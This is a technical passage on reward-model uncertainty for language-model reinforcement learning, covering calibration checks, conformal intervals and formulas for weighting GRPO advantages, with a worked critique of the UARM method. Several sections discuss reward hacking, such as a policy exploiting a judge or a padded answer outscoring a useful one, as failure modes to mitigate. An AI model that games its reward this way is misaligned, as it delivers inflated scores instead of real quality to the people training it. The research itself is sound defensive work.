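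Interval coverage also tests the size of the variance. If errors are roughly normal, the range within 1.645 standard deviations of the score should contain the correct reward 90% of the time. Model A's standard deviations are three times too small, so its ranges would contain the correct reward only about 42% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) applies both kinds of check to language models that predict numbers, comparing the spread of repeated predictions with the actual error and measuring the coverage of 90% intervals. Coverage is best calculated within each bin, because intervals that are too wide for easy answers and too narrow for hard ones can still reach 90% coverage overall.

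A simpler check is to compare the average squared error on the half of the answers with the lowest predicted variance to the error on all the answers. If the two are about the same, as they would be for model B, a gate would suppress accurate scores as often as inaccurate ones. The check is worth repeating with the shortest half of the answers. If their error is as low as that of the low-variance half, the variance may measure little more than length.

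Expected calibration error (ECE) applies to probabilities, such as the predicted chance that one answer beats another. It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ and averages the gap between prediction and outcome:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{observed frequency in } B_m - \text{average prediction in } B_m\big|.$$

If a reward model predicts a 90% chance of winning for each of 100 answers and 75 of them win, the gap in that bin is 0.15. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. A low ECE is weak evidence on its own, because always predicting the average success rate gives an ECE of 0. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore report ECE but do not use it to choose between methods. They rely on measures such as the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the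 outcome, which also improves when a model tells good answers from bad ones. Neither ECE nor the Brier score tests the predicted variance directly, so a reward model can have well-calibrated preference probabilities and a useless variance output.

### Ranking and scale

Some gates only need the predicted variances to be in the right order. For example, a gate that drops the 20% of answers with the highest variances would make the same decisions if all the variances were nine times larger. A fixed cut-off depends on their scale, but a developer can choose it using held-out data.

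A smooth weight needs the right scale as well. One natural formula compares the variance of the true rewards, $\tau^2$, with the error variance, $\sigma^2$:

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

With a signal variance of 1 and a predicted standard deviation of 1, the weight is 0.5. If the typical error is really 3, the error variance is 9 and the weight should be 0.1, so the update is five times too strong.

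A lower learning rate would not fix this, because the weights are also wrong relative to each other. For two answers with true error variances of 0.25 and 9, the weights should be 0.8 and 0.1, a ratio of 8. If the predicted variances are nine times too small, the weights are 0.97 and 0.5, a ratio of only about 2. Multiplying every variance by nine solves the problem for model A, where the factor is the same everywhere, but no single multiplier can correct model B.

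### What stands in for the true reward

In practice nobody observes $r^*$, so every test uses a substitute.

Held-out preferences are the easiest data to get, since a developer who trained a reward model already has comparisons. But each comparison records only which answer won. The developer can use them to check whether the reward model makes more mistakes when the predicted variance is high. Mistakes are also more common when two scores are close, so a fair test compares pairs with similar score gaps.

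Developers can estimate the average opinion of an answer by collecting several ratings of it. If individual ratings have a variance of 1 around that opinion, the mean of four ratings has an error variance of 0.25. This inflates the observed squared error, so the developer should subtract it. An ensemble's disagreement should match the squared difference between the score and the average opinion, whereas a variance head trained on individual ratings should match the squared difference between the score and a single new rating.

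A gold reward model can label any number of answers, including the policy's own. Its scores may need rescaling before they are compared with the reward model's, and the comparison measures only the difference between the two models. If both overrate long answers, the error on long answers will look small.

For reasoning tasks, researchers can estimate the value of a partial solution by Monte Carlo sampling. A language model finishes the solution several times, and the share of correct final answers estimates the chance of success. With eight continuations, the standard error is as high as 0.18, so sampling noise alone can add about 0.03 to the average squared error. For complete solutions, researchers only have to check the final answer against an answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor checked every answer their policy produced this way but gave the result no weight in the reward, which let them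 measure the reward's error without affecting training.

### A comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ* uses held-out preferences to test four ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty: an ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen language model, an ensemble of eight adapters, Monte Carlo dropout with 20 random masks, and a Bayesian linear last layer. The researchers started from either general Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. For the adapters and dropout, which need more compute, they used models with at most 4 billion parameters. They trained on three datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and evaluated on RewardBench.

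Each method produces a score $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, which define an interval $r \pm \beta u$. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers do not overlap. For example, if the scores are 3 and 0.5 and $\beta u = 1$ for both, the intervals run from 2 to 4 and from −0.5 to 1.5, so the model confidently ranks the first answer higher. The confident-true rate is the share of all comparisons in which the prediction is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share in which it is confident and wrong. The confident-false rate matters more for a gate, because these errors would enter the policy update at nearly full weight.

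The intervals also give bounds on the preference probability. In the example, the smallest plausible gap between the scores is 0.5 and the largest is 4.5, so the probability that the first answer wins lies between 62% and 99%. The expected bound calibration error measures how far observed win rates fall outside these bounds on average. A bin contributes nothing if its bound holds. If the lower bounds in a bin average 62% but the first answers win only 55% of the time, the bin contributes an error of 0.07, weighted by its share of the data.

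The ECE was mostly below 0.10 and the bound error mostly below 0.04. These low values are easy to achieve, since bounds of 0% and 100% would have no bound error, and the researchers had already discarded settings with an ECE above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01 on validation data. The multiplier $\beta$ was 2 for the head ensemble and dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian layer, so the width of the intervals partly reflects a tuning choice.

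To rank the models, *RewardUQ* combines the two confidence rates with the accuracy $p$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{confident-true rate}}{p + 0.2(1-p)} - \frac{\text{confident-false rate}}{(1-p) + 0.2p}.$$

The Bayesian layer came first in most settings but fell behind the head ensemble on one of the three datasets. Model size and initialisation had the most effect, and starting from a Skywork reward model helped the Bayesian layer and the head ensemble most. Gains in the ranking score shrank as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Bound error rose sharply in one configuration, the head ensemble on the general 32-billion-parameter model.

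The ranking score is a poor guide for choosing a gate because it can favor a model whose confident predictions are wrong more often. Consider a model with 80% accuracy that is confident and right in 40% of comparisons and confident and wrong in 4%. It scores 0.37, and 9% of its confident predictions are wrong. A model with the same accuracy but no uncertainty estimate is treated as always confident. It scores 0.40, even though 20% of its confident predictions are wrong. A developer who wants a gate should look separately at how often a model is confident and right and how often it is confident and wrong. *RewardUQ* also doesn't show how the methods behave on a policy's answers during training, since it deliberately includes no reinforcement learning.

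### Reward models that score reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Researchers often interpret the score as the probability that continuing from that step will lead to a correct final answer. They can estimate the same probability with Monte Carlo sampling, which lets them measure the error of individual scores.

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) found that these models systematically overestimate success. They tested a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on solutions by six language models. The problems came from MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style questions, and from the 2024 and 2025 editions of the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The table gives Brier scores for three of the six language models, before and after the researchers' correction.

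| Model solving the problems | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.289 | 0.072 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.148 | 0.083 | 0.414 | 0.069 |

Almost all of the error was in one direction. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, overestimates accounted for 0.402 of the 0.414.

Park and colleagues found that simple recalibration typically failed on AIME. They tried temperature scaling (dividing the model's raw outputs by a constant), isotonic regression (fitting an increasing function from old scores to new ones), and histogram binning (replacing each score with the average success rate of similar scores). All three use only the score, so if 0.8 means a 75% chance of success on an ordinary problem and a 10% chance on an AIME problem, they can't correct both. The researchers' own method fine-tunes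 the reward model to predict quantiles of the success rate, so it can use the content of the problem. Some of its gain on AIME was easy to achieve, because Llama-3.2-1B solves only about 0.4% of those problems and a model that always predicted failure would get a near-perfect Brier score.

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) corrects the scores with conditional optimal transport instead. This substantially improved calibration for reward models that already ranked solutions reliably, which fits the distinction between models A and B above.

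Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate two causes of error. Let $q^{\pi_1}$ be the chance of success for the language model that produced the training labels, and $q^{\pi_2}$ the chance for the model that now solves the problems. Then

$$r - q^{\pi_2} = (r - q^{\pi_1}) + (q^{\pi_1} - q^{\pi_2}).$$

The first term is the reward model's own error, and the second comes from the change of solver. If a strong model can finish a partial solution 80% of the time and a weak one 30%, a reward model that correctly learned the strong model's chances is wrong by 0.5 for the weak one. Ensemble members trained on the same labels would share this 0.5 error. In reinforcement learning, the solver is the policy, whose chance of success changes with every update.

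BayesianPRM uses an ensemble of heads and a small network that, for each partial solution, gives more weight to the heads it predicts will be accurate. It then shifts weight towards the heads with lower scores to counter overestimation. Its Brier score averaged 0.173 on four visual reasoning benchmarks, compared with 0.209 for a standard process reward model. The largest improvement was on MathVision, from 0.203 to 0.141. BetaPRM, which predicts a whole distribution over the chance of success, averaged 0.225, worse than the standard model. It still picked slightly better answers from groups of 16 than the standard model did, probably because picking depends on how the answers are ranked.

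BayesianPRM's results show that an ensemble can make scores more accurate. But the Brier scores evaluate only the final reward, so they don't show whether the ensemble's disagreement identifies the inaccurate scores, as a gate would need it to.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adjusts the width of intervals so that they reach a chosen coverage. It needs a calibration set of $n$ answers with known rewards. For each answer, the developer divides the size of the error by the predicted standard deviation $\sigma$. For 90% coverage, the developer sorts these ratios from smallest to largest and takes the one in position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up, as the multiplier $q$. The interval for a new answer with predicted reward $r$ is then $r \pm q\sigma$.

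With 99 calibration answers, $q$ is the 90th smallest ratio. Normal errors with the right scale would give a $q$ of about 1.645, so a $q$ of 4.9 means the standard deviations are about three times too small. Dividing by $\sigma$ is essential for a gate because every interval would otherwise have the same width and every answer would get the same weight.

*C-GRPO* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to GRPO, states the coverage guarantee for any fixed policy. If the method allows a miss rate of $\delta$, the coverage lies between $1-\delta$ and $1-\delta+1/(n+1)$. This holds because the new answer's ratio is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ ratios. With 99 calibration answers, for example, it falls among the lowest 90 with probability 90%. The guarantee holds for any distribution of errors and any reward model, though a bad reward model produces wide intervals. It is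 only an average over answers, so 90% coverage could mean 95% on four-fifths of the answers and 70% on the rest.

The proof depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration answers and the new answer are equally likely to appear in any order. This holds if they all come from the same policy and the same source of prompts. Training violates this assumption because each update changes the policy. *Coverage You Can Steer* (2026) concludes that using reinforcement learning to search for neural network designs necessarily violates it too.

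*C-GRPO* bounds the loss of coverage by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A distance of 0.3 could reduce 90% coverage to 60%. Small changes in the probabilities of individual tokens add up over a long answer, so the distance may approach 1 after modest training, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Pan and colleagues calibrate their intervals once, before training the policy, so they have no guarantee for the answers it produces later.

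One remedy is to give more weight to calibration answers that resemble the current policy's. The weight is a density ratio, meaning how often a kind of answer occurs now divided by how often it occurred in the calibration data. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such ratios are difficult to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces, such as the space of whole answers. Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, avoid this by reducing each answer to a small set of judgements by a language model. At every training step they sample new answers from the policy and train a classifier to distinguish judgements of these answers from judgements of the original ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a particular judgement an 80% chance of being new, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. When the current policy's answers have become very unlike the calibration data, the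 interval can widen to the whole range of possible rewards.

This remedy assumes that answers given the same judgement have roughly the same distribution of true rewards before and after training. Reward hacking violates that assumption. When a policy learns to exploit the judge, its answers are worse than earlier answers that received the same judgement, so the intervals stay narrow around scores that are too high.

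### Calibration when the inputs change

Reward model errors that hardly matter at the start of policy training can dominate later. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound on the reward error that multiplies the reward model's training error by a factor that grows as the policy moves away from the training data. For example, if a style of answer makes up 1% of the training data and 50% of the policy's output, errors on that style count 50 times as much. A calibration test on the original data would give those errors almost no weight.

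The best direct evidence about calibration during training comes from Agnihotri and Kapoor, who tested their own company's judge. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, froze it, and used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems for 100 steps. Over the policy's 25,600 answers, the judge's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge whose probabilities came directly from the same underlying language model. The gap between the reward and the truth stayed stable. So calibration can hold for at least a short run on tasks with clear answers.

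Hard problems were an exception. When the researchers trained only on 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the judge gave an average success probability of 28%, but the true rate was 17%. The overall ECE alone would not have shown this overestimate.

Results for other neural networks are less encouraging. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied 16 networks that classify satellite images. Each was a frozen network with a small trained layer on top, much like a reward model built on a frozen language model. They fitted temperature scaling on 400 clean images and then added simulated clouds. At medium severity, the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery had an average ECE of 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. Calibration on clean images also barely predicted which networks would be well calibrated on cloudy ones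 (rank correlation 0.07).

Other methods helped only partly. Ensembles of five trained layers reduced the error somewhat at medium severity but made one network worse at the highest severity. A Gaussian process layer, related to the distance-aware head described earlier, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. Discarding the least confident 10% of predictions, which resembles a threshold gate, stopped improving accuracy as the clouds thickened, because many of the wrong predictions were confident.

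Clouds on satellite images are very different from a policy's answers, so these numbers shouldn't be transferred to reward models. In one respect the comparison is probably too optimistic about reward models, because reinforcement learning favours answers that the reward model overrates, while the satellite images aren't selected for the network's mistakes.

### A test procedure

The following procedure tests the predicted variance on the kind of answers a policy produces during training. It requires one pilot run and a few thousand labels.

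1. Train a policy without a gate and save it at several points, for example at the start, after a quarter of the run, halfway and at the end.
2. Sample groups of answers to held-out prompts from each saved policy. Label about 500 randomly chosen answers per policy with the best available substitute for the true reward, plus a separate set of the highest-scoring answers, where overrated ones are most likely to be.
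3. Correct the scale of the variance using only the starting policy's answers. Keep that correction for the later policies, because a gate calibrated before training would have to do the same.
4. For each saved policy separately, compare predicted variance with squared error in five bins, measure the coverage of 90% intervals, and calculate the error on the least uncertain half. With 100 independent answers per bin and roughly normal errors, the average squared error has a relative standard error of about 14%. Answers to the same prompt are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.
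5. Repeat the checks on long answers, on hard prompts, and on each important topic or language.
6. Choose the gate according to the worst result among the later policies. If both ranking and scale hold up, a smooth weight is reasonable. If only the ranking does, a threshold that drops a fixed share of answers is safer. If the least uncertain half is no more accurate than the rest, the variance should not affect training.
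7. Run a short training run with the chosen gate and repeat step 4 on its answers. The gate changes which answers the policy learns from, so the policy may move towards errors that the pilot run never produced, especially those with a low predicted variance.

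## Turning the variance into a weight on the policy gradient

A developer who trusts the predicted variance still has to choose how to turn it into a weight and where in the calculation to apply that weight. Both choices affect what the policy optimises.

### Shrinking a score towards the mean

Suppose a score is the true reward plus an error, $r = r^* + \varepsilon$. Across the policy's answers to a prompt, the true rewards have mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$. The errors average zero, have variance $\sigma^2$ and are unrelated to the true rewards. One way to estimate the true reward is to keep only a fraction $w$ of the score's distance from the mean:

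$$\hat r = m + w\,(r - m).$$

The average squared error of this estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big] = (1-w)^2\tau^2 + w^2\sigma^2.$$

The first term is the cost of shrinking real differences in quality, and the second is the scoring error that remains. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best fraction:

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

For example, suppose the mean is 5, the variance of the true rewards is 4 and the error variance is 12. The weight is then 0.25, so a score of 13 becomes an estimate of 7. The average squared error is 12 when using the scores unchanged, 4 when always using the mean, and 3 when using the shrunken estimate. If true rewards and errors are both normal, no other formula based on the score has a lower average squared error.

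Subtracting $m$ from the estimate leaves $w(r-m)$, which is the weighted advantage. A weighted update is therefore an ordinary update that uses the best estimate of the true reward instead of the raw score.

A reward model's errors are a stronger reason to weight updates by predicted variance than random noise alone would be. Independent noise with mean zero makes the gradient more variable but leaves its expected value unchanged. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) works out this effect for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. A reward model, however, normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so sampling the answer again does not average the error away.

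The assumption that the errors average zero is the most likely to fail. If the policy has learned a style that the reward model overrates by 5 points, the best estimate is $m + w(r - 5 - m)$. Weighting alone leaves a fraction $w$ of that bias in the update, or 1.25 points in the example above.

The formula also needs a value for $\tau^2$. A developer can estimate it by subtracting the average error variance from the observed variance of the scores in a group, but the estimate is imprecise for small groups. For roughly normal scores, the observed variance has a relative standard error of about 82% with four answers and 53% with eight. Averaging the estimates over all the prompts in a batch gives a steadier value, but treats every prompt as if its answers varied equally in quality.

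### Other formulas for the weight

The table compares the shrinkage weight with three alternatives. The exponential weight is $e^{-\beta\sigma^2}$, with $\beta$ chosen so that this weight, like the shrinkage weight, equals 0.5 when the error variance equals $\tau^2$. The inverse-variance weight is $\tau^2/\sigma^2$, and the threshold drops answers whose error variance exceeds $2\tau^2$.

| Error variance divided by $\tau^2$ | Shrinkage | Inverse variance | Exponential | Threshold |
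|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0 |

Inverse-variance weights are the standard choice for averaging several measurements of one quantity. *WIMLE* (2026), a method for continuous control tasks such as moving a simulated robot, uses them to train a critic, a network that predicts future reward. It proves that they give the unbiased estimate with the least variance when the critic is linear, and that any positive weights leave the correct solution of the critic's equation unchanged. Neither guarantee applies to the policy gradient. A linear critic can rely on precise data points instead of noisy ones because they all help to estimate the same parameters, but each of the policy's answers has its own true reward, so a precise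 score for one answer does not replace a noisy score for another. Inverse-variance weights would make an answer with an error variance of 0.01 count 10,000 times as much as one with a variance of 100, even if the two were equally good. The shrinkage weight behaves like the inverse variance when errors are large but levels off at 1 when they are small.

Exponential weights fall much faster. *TIMBRE* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train vision-language models without labelled answers. It measures how far the model's confidence in an answer shifts when the image is altered or the question is reworded, and it gives altered versions with larger shifts less weight in a vote on the right answer. In a gate, the fast fall removes nearly all the bias from answers with very high variance, but it also makes the weight sensitive to scale. If every predicted variance is nine times too large,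 a weight that should be 0.5 becomes 0.1 under shrinkage and 0.002 under the exponential.

A threshold like the one Lou and colleagues used to filter training pairs leaves the policy nothing to learn from the discarded answers unless another signal takes over. *Gated-BEPO* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides such a signal for agents that act over many steps. It estimates the value of each step by comparing different attempts that passed through the same state. A gate admits this estimate only if the attempts went on to at least two different next states. Otherwise, the step's credit comes entirely from the outcome of the whole attempt, which is a cruder signal but doesn't depend on that comparison.

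Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive a weight that depends on the advantage as well as on uncertainty. They calculate the smallest change to the reward model's last layer that would flip the sign of an answer's advantage. If $h_j$ is the hidden state of answer $j$ and $\bar h$ is the group's mean, this distance is $\Delta_j = |A_j| / \lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert$, and the weight is

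$$\rho_j = 1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j} = 1 - \frac{\epsilon\,\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}{|A_j|},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the change to guard against. The norm $\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert$ serves as a rough standard deviation. If the last layer's weights had independent errors of equal size, the error in the centred score would be proportional to it. The method therefore resembles a Bayesian last layer that leaves out the training data, which makes it usable with a reward model whose data is not public.

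Multiplying the advantage by $\rho_j$ subtracts a fixed allowance from its magnitude. With an allowance of 0.5, an advantage of 2 becomes 1.5, and an advantage of 0.2 becomes −0.3. A weight between 0 and 1 could not change the sign in this way. Ono and colleagues deliberately keep the negative weights, and they set $\epsilon$ in each batch so that a chosen share of the answers gets one. Large advantages lose only a small fraction of their magnitude, which is a drawback when a large advantage comes from an exploit. If two answers have the same uncertainty, the one with the more inflated score gets the higher weight.

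### Where to apply the weight

The weight should multiply a score's distance from a baseline, not the raw score. A weight below 1 pulls a raw score towards zero, and zero has no meaning on a Bradley-Terry scale. Suppose three answers score −2, −3 and −8, and their weights are 1, 1 and 0.1. The weighted scores are −2, −3 and −0.8, so the worst answer becomes the best. Adding 10 to every original score changes no predicted preference, but the scores are then 8, 7 and 2, and the weighted scores are 8, 7 and 0.2. The worst answer now stays last, by a wider margin than before weighting.

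In GRPO, the weight should also come after the division by the group's standard deviation. If all the scores for a prompt get the same factor $c$, it cancels:

$$\frac{c\,r_i - c\,\text{mean}(r)}{c\,\text{std}(r)} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If the weight is applied before standardisation, dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor shared by all of a prompt's scores. A prompt whose scores are all unreliable would then affect the policy as much as any other. Yan and colleagues avoid this by standardising the step-level credit before gating it. Dr. GRPO omits this division, so the factor remains in either order.

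Standardisation already weakens the useful part of a noisy signal. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, analyse rewards of 0 or 1 that random errors sometimes flip. If errors flip a fifth of the 0s and a fifth of the 1s, their formulas imply that the expected gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers falls to 60% of its noise-free size on prompts that the policy solves half the time, and to 41% on prompts that it solves a tenth of the time. They estimate how often rewards flip and restore the lost signal, so that the expected gradient is right. A reliability weight works in the opposite direction, accepting a biased gradient to let less error through.

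The optimiser also affects what a weight can do. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, treat the overall size of the weights as an implicit change in the learning rate. Under plain gradient ascent, halving every advantage does halve the step. Most language-model training uses Adam, which divides a running average of the gradient, $\hat m$, by the square root of a running average of its square, $\hat v$:

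$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}.$$

Halving every gradient halves both the numerator and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ in Adam's update, so the step stays almost the same once the running averages have caught up. If the policy drifts until the average weight falls from 0.8 to 0.4, Adam will largely undo the reduction instead of letting learning slow by half. The weights still change how much each answer contributes relative to the others, because Adam rescales the summed gradient and not each answer's share of it.

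If training includes a KL penalty, the weight does not apply to it, so halving all the weights doubles the penalty's influence relative to the reward and keeps the policy closer to the reference model. A developer who wants training to slow down when scores become unreliable should reduce the learning rate directly, for example by scaling it in proportion to the average weight.

### How the weight changes the objective

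In ordinary training the baseline $b$ makes no difference to the expected gradient. Its contribution is $b\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta] = b\,\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[1]$, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. With a weight that differs between answers, the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[w\,r] - b\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[w].$$

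The last term is not zero. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[w]$ points towards answers for which the reward model predicts lower variance. A lower baseline pushes the policy in that direction, and a higher one pushes it towards answers with higher predicted variance. In the shrinkage formula, the baseline is the value an answer gets if its score carries no information, so it should be the best guess at the average true reward.

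In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) examine the same problem for a different kind of weight. When answers come from a slightly different policy than the one in training, developers reweight them by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities and usually clip extreme ratios. Han and Hu show that after clipping, adding a constant to every reward changes the expected gradient. They remove this dependence by using the covariance between the reward and the weighted gradient of the log-probability. An update with the group mean as baseline estimates this covariance, up to a constant factor.

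The same algebra applies to a reliability weight that is equal for every token of an answer. With a fixed baseline, adding 100 to all the scores would add $100\,\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[w]$ to the gradient, and the policy would mostly learn to write answers with a low predicted variance. With the group mean as the baseline, the constant cancels, as it would with any other average that shifts with the scores, so this test does not show that the ordinary mean is the right baseline.

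Subtracting the ordinary mean can make an answer more likely even when it scores below that mean. Take a policy with three equally likely answers to a prompt and a separate adjustable parameter for the probability of each. The answers score 4, 1 and 1, with weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 1. The mean is 2, so the weighted advantages are 0.4, −0.1 and −1.0, and their average is about −0.23. An answer gains probability if its weighted advantage is above that average. Training therefore moves probability away from the third answer, which is clearly poor, and partly to the second, which is probably poor but hard to judge.

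A baseline that uses the reliability weights avoids this:

$$b_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

In the example it is about 1.46, and the weighted advantages become 0.51, −0.05 and −0.46. They sum to zero, so the second answer now becomes slightly less likely. For large groups, the gradient with this baseline is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[w r] - \frac{\mathbb{E}[w r]}{\mathbb{E}[w]}\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[w] = \mathbb{E}[w]\;\nabla_\theta\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[w r]}{\mathbb{E}[w]}.$$

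The policy thus maximises the weighted average score of its answers. Some of the side effect remains, because a poor answer lowers this average less if its score is uncertain. Keeping the ordinary mean and subtracting the average weighted advantage afterwards would not help, because subtracting a constant from the weighted advantages does not change the expected gradient.

Unbalanced advantages can cause trouble in practice because training often reuses answers from a slightly older policy. A constant added to the advantages averages out in theory, but with older answers it does not fully cancel. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that shifting the baseline in this situation can make training more pessimistic, meaning more cautious about answers that the data covers poorly. *ASymPO* (2026) traces instability in asynchronous training to positive and negative advantages whose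 effects on the loss no longer offset each other.

Decugis and colleagues measured the effect of such an imbalance in programming tasks with rewards of 0 or 1. When they weakened the updates from failed answers, the policy quickly settled on a narrow set of solutions. When they strengthened those updates, the policy kept more variety and learned fast at first, but its changes were largely confined to a single direction in the output layer, and performance later degraded. A gate can produce either imbalance, because the weight mainly weakens negative updates if the reward model is least certain about its lowest scores, and positive updates if it is least certain about its highest scores.

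### Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling

Pan and colleagues combine a variance, a conformal calibration and a shrinkage weight in one method, Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling (UARM). They train a reward model with the pinball loss to predict $K+1$ evenly spaced quantiles of the rating that an answer would get, and use the median as the score. Neighbouring quantiles form $K$ bins, and each should contain the true rating with probability $1/K$. Narrow bins mean that the predicted probability is concentrated in a small range of ratings.

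The calibration step sets how many bins an interval should include. For each answer in a held-out set, Pan and colleagues find the narrowest run of neighbouring bins that contains the actual rating and count its bins. For 90% coverage, they choose a count $\hat m$ large enough for about 90% of the held-out answers. With 20 bins and accurate quantiles, $\hat m$ would be about 18. A new answer's interval is its narrowest run of $\hat m$ bins, and the interval's width $\varphi$ measures the answer's uncertainty. The interval cannot extend beyond the outermost quantiles, so if the model places all its quantiles too high for an unfamiliar answer, calibration cannot correct them.

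During policy training, UARM converts each width into a noise variance:

$$\sigma_{\text{noise},i}^2 = \left(\frac{\varphi_i}{z}\right)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for a 90% interval. It then subtracts the average noise from the observed variance $\sigma^2$ of the group's scores to get the signal variance:

$$\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2 = \max\big(0,\ \sigma^2 - \bar\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2\big) + \zeta.$$

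The small constant $\zeta$ prevents division by zero. The weight and the weighted advantage are

$$w_i = \left(1 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{noise},i}^2}{\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \tilde A_i = w_i\,\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma_{\text{signal}}},$$

where $\mu$ is the ordinary group mean. This $w_i$ is the shrinkage weight with its numerator and denominator divided by the signal variance, which plays the role of $\tau^2$.

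The conversion from interval width to noise is off by a factor of two, at least for normal errors. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side, so its full width is 3.29 standard deviations. Dividing that width by $z = 1.645$ instead of $2z$ gives twice the standard deviation and four times the variance. If the signal variance is 4 and the true error variance is 1, the weight should be 0.8, but the inflated noise variance of 4 reduces it to 0.5.

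The inflated noise estimate also makes the estimated signal variance too low. Suppose the scores in a group have a variance of 10, of which 2.5 comes from errors. The signal variance should be 7.5, but UARM estimates the noise at 10, which leaves no signal, so the policy learns almost nothing from the group. This happens whenever errors account for a quarter or more of the observed variance.

Pan and colleagues state that UARM reduces to standard GRPO when all the answers in a group have the same noise. It actually reduces to a scaled-down version. With equal noise, the observed variance is the sum of signal and noise, apart from $\zeta$, and the formula simplifies to

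$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

If noise makes up half the observed variance, every advantage is 71% of its GRPO value. The two methods agree only when there is no noise. The reduction is sensible, since a prompt with unreliable scores should count for less. Adam does not undo the reduction, because it differs between prompts.

### One group of answers worked through

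Pan and colleagues' case study, in which a padded answer outscores a short, useful one, shows how the parts of the formula interact. If the other two answers score 5.5 and 2.5, the mean of 9.0 and the advantages match those in the case study. Suppose the noise variance is 1 for the first three answers and 100 for the padded one.

Subtracting the average noise of 25.75 from the observed variance of 44.1 leaves a signal variance of about 18.4, whose square root is 4.29. The weight is 18.4/19.4 = 0.95 for the first three answers and 18.4/118.4 = 0.16 for the padded one. The table gives the resulting advantages and two modifications of the formula.

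| Answer | Score | Noise variance | GRPO | UARM | UARM with weighted mean | Weighted mean and signal variance from reliable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and useful | 8.0 | 1 | −0.15 | −0.22 | +0.42 | +0.97 |
| Second | 5.5 | 1 | −0.53 | −0.77 | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| Third | 2.5 | 1 | −0.98 | −1.44 | −0.79 | −1.22 |
| Padded | 20.0 | 100 | +1.66 | +0.40 | +0.50 | +0.28 |

UARM cuts the padded answer's advantage by about three quarters, but it also pushes the useful answer down harder than GRPO does, because the inflated score still keeps the mean at 9.0 and dividing by 4.29 instead of 6.64 enlarges the error. Ono and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own method, where one large error can shift the group mean and flip the signs of other answers' advantages.

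Weighting the mean by reliability lowers it to 6.09, which raises the useful answer's advantage to +0.42 and the padded answer's to +0.50. The padded answer is still the most strongly reinforced in the group.

The remaining problem is the signal variance, the estimate of how much true rewards vary. The padded score accounts for most of the spread in the group, so it raises this estimate, and a higher estimate increases the padded answer's weight. Correcting only the factor-of-two error would make this worse. The noise variances would drop to 0.25 and 25, the padded answer's weight would increase to 0.60, and with the ordinary mean its advantage would be +1.08.

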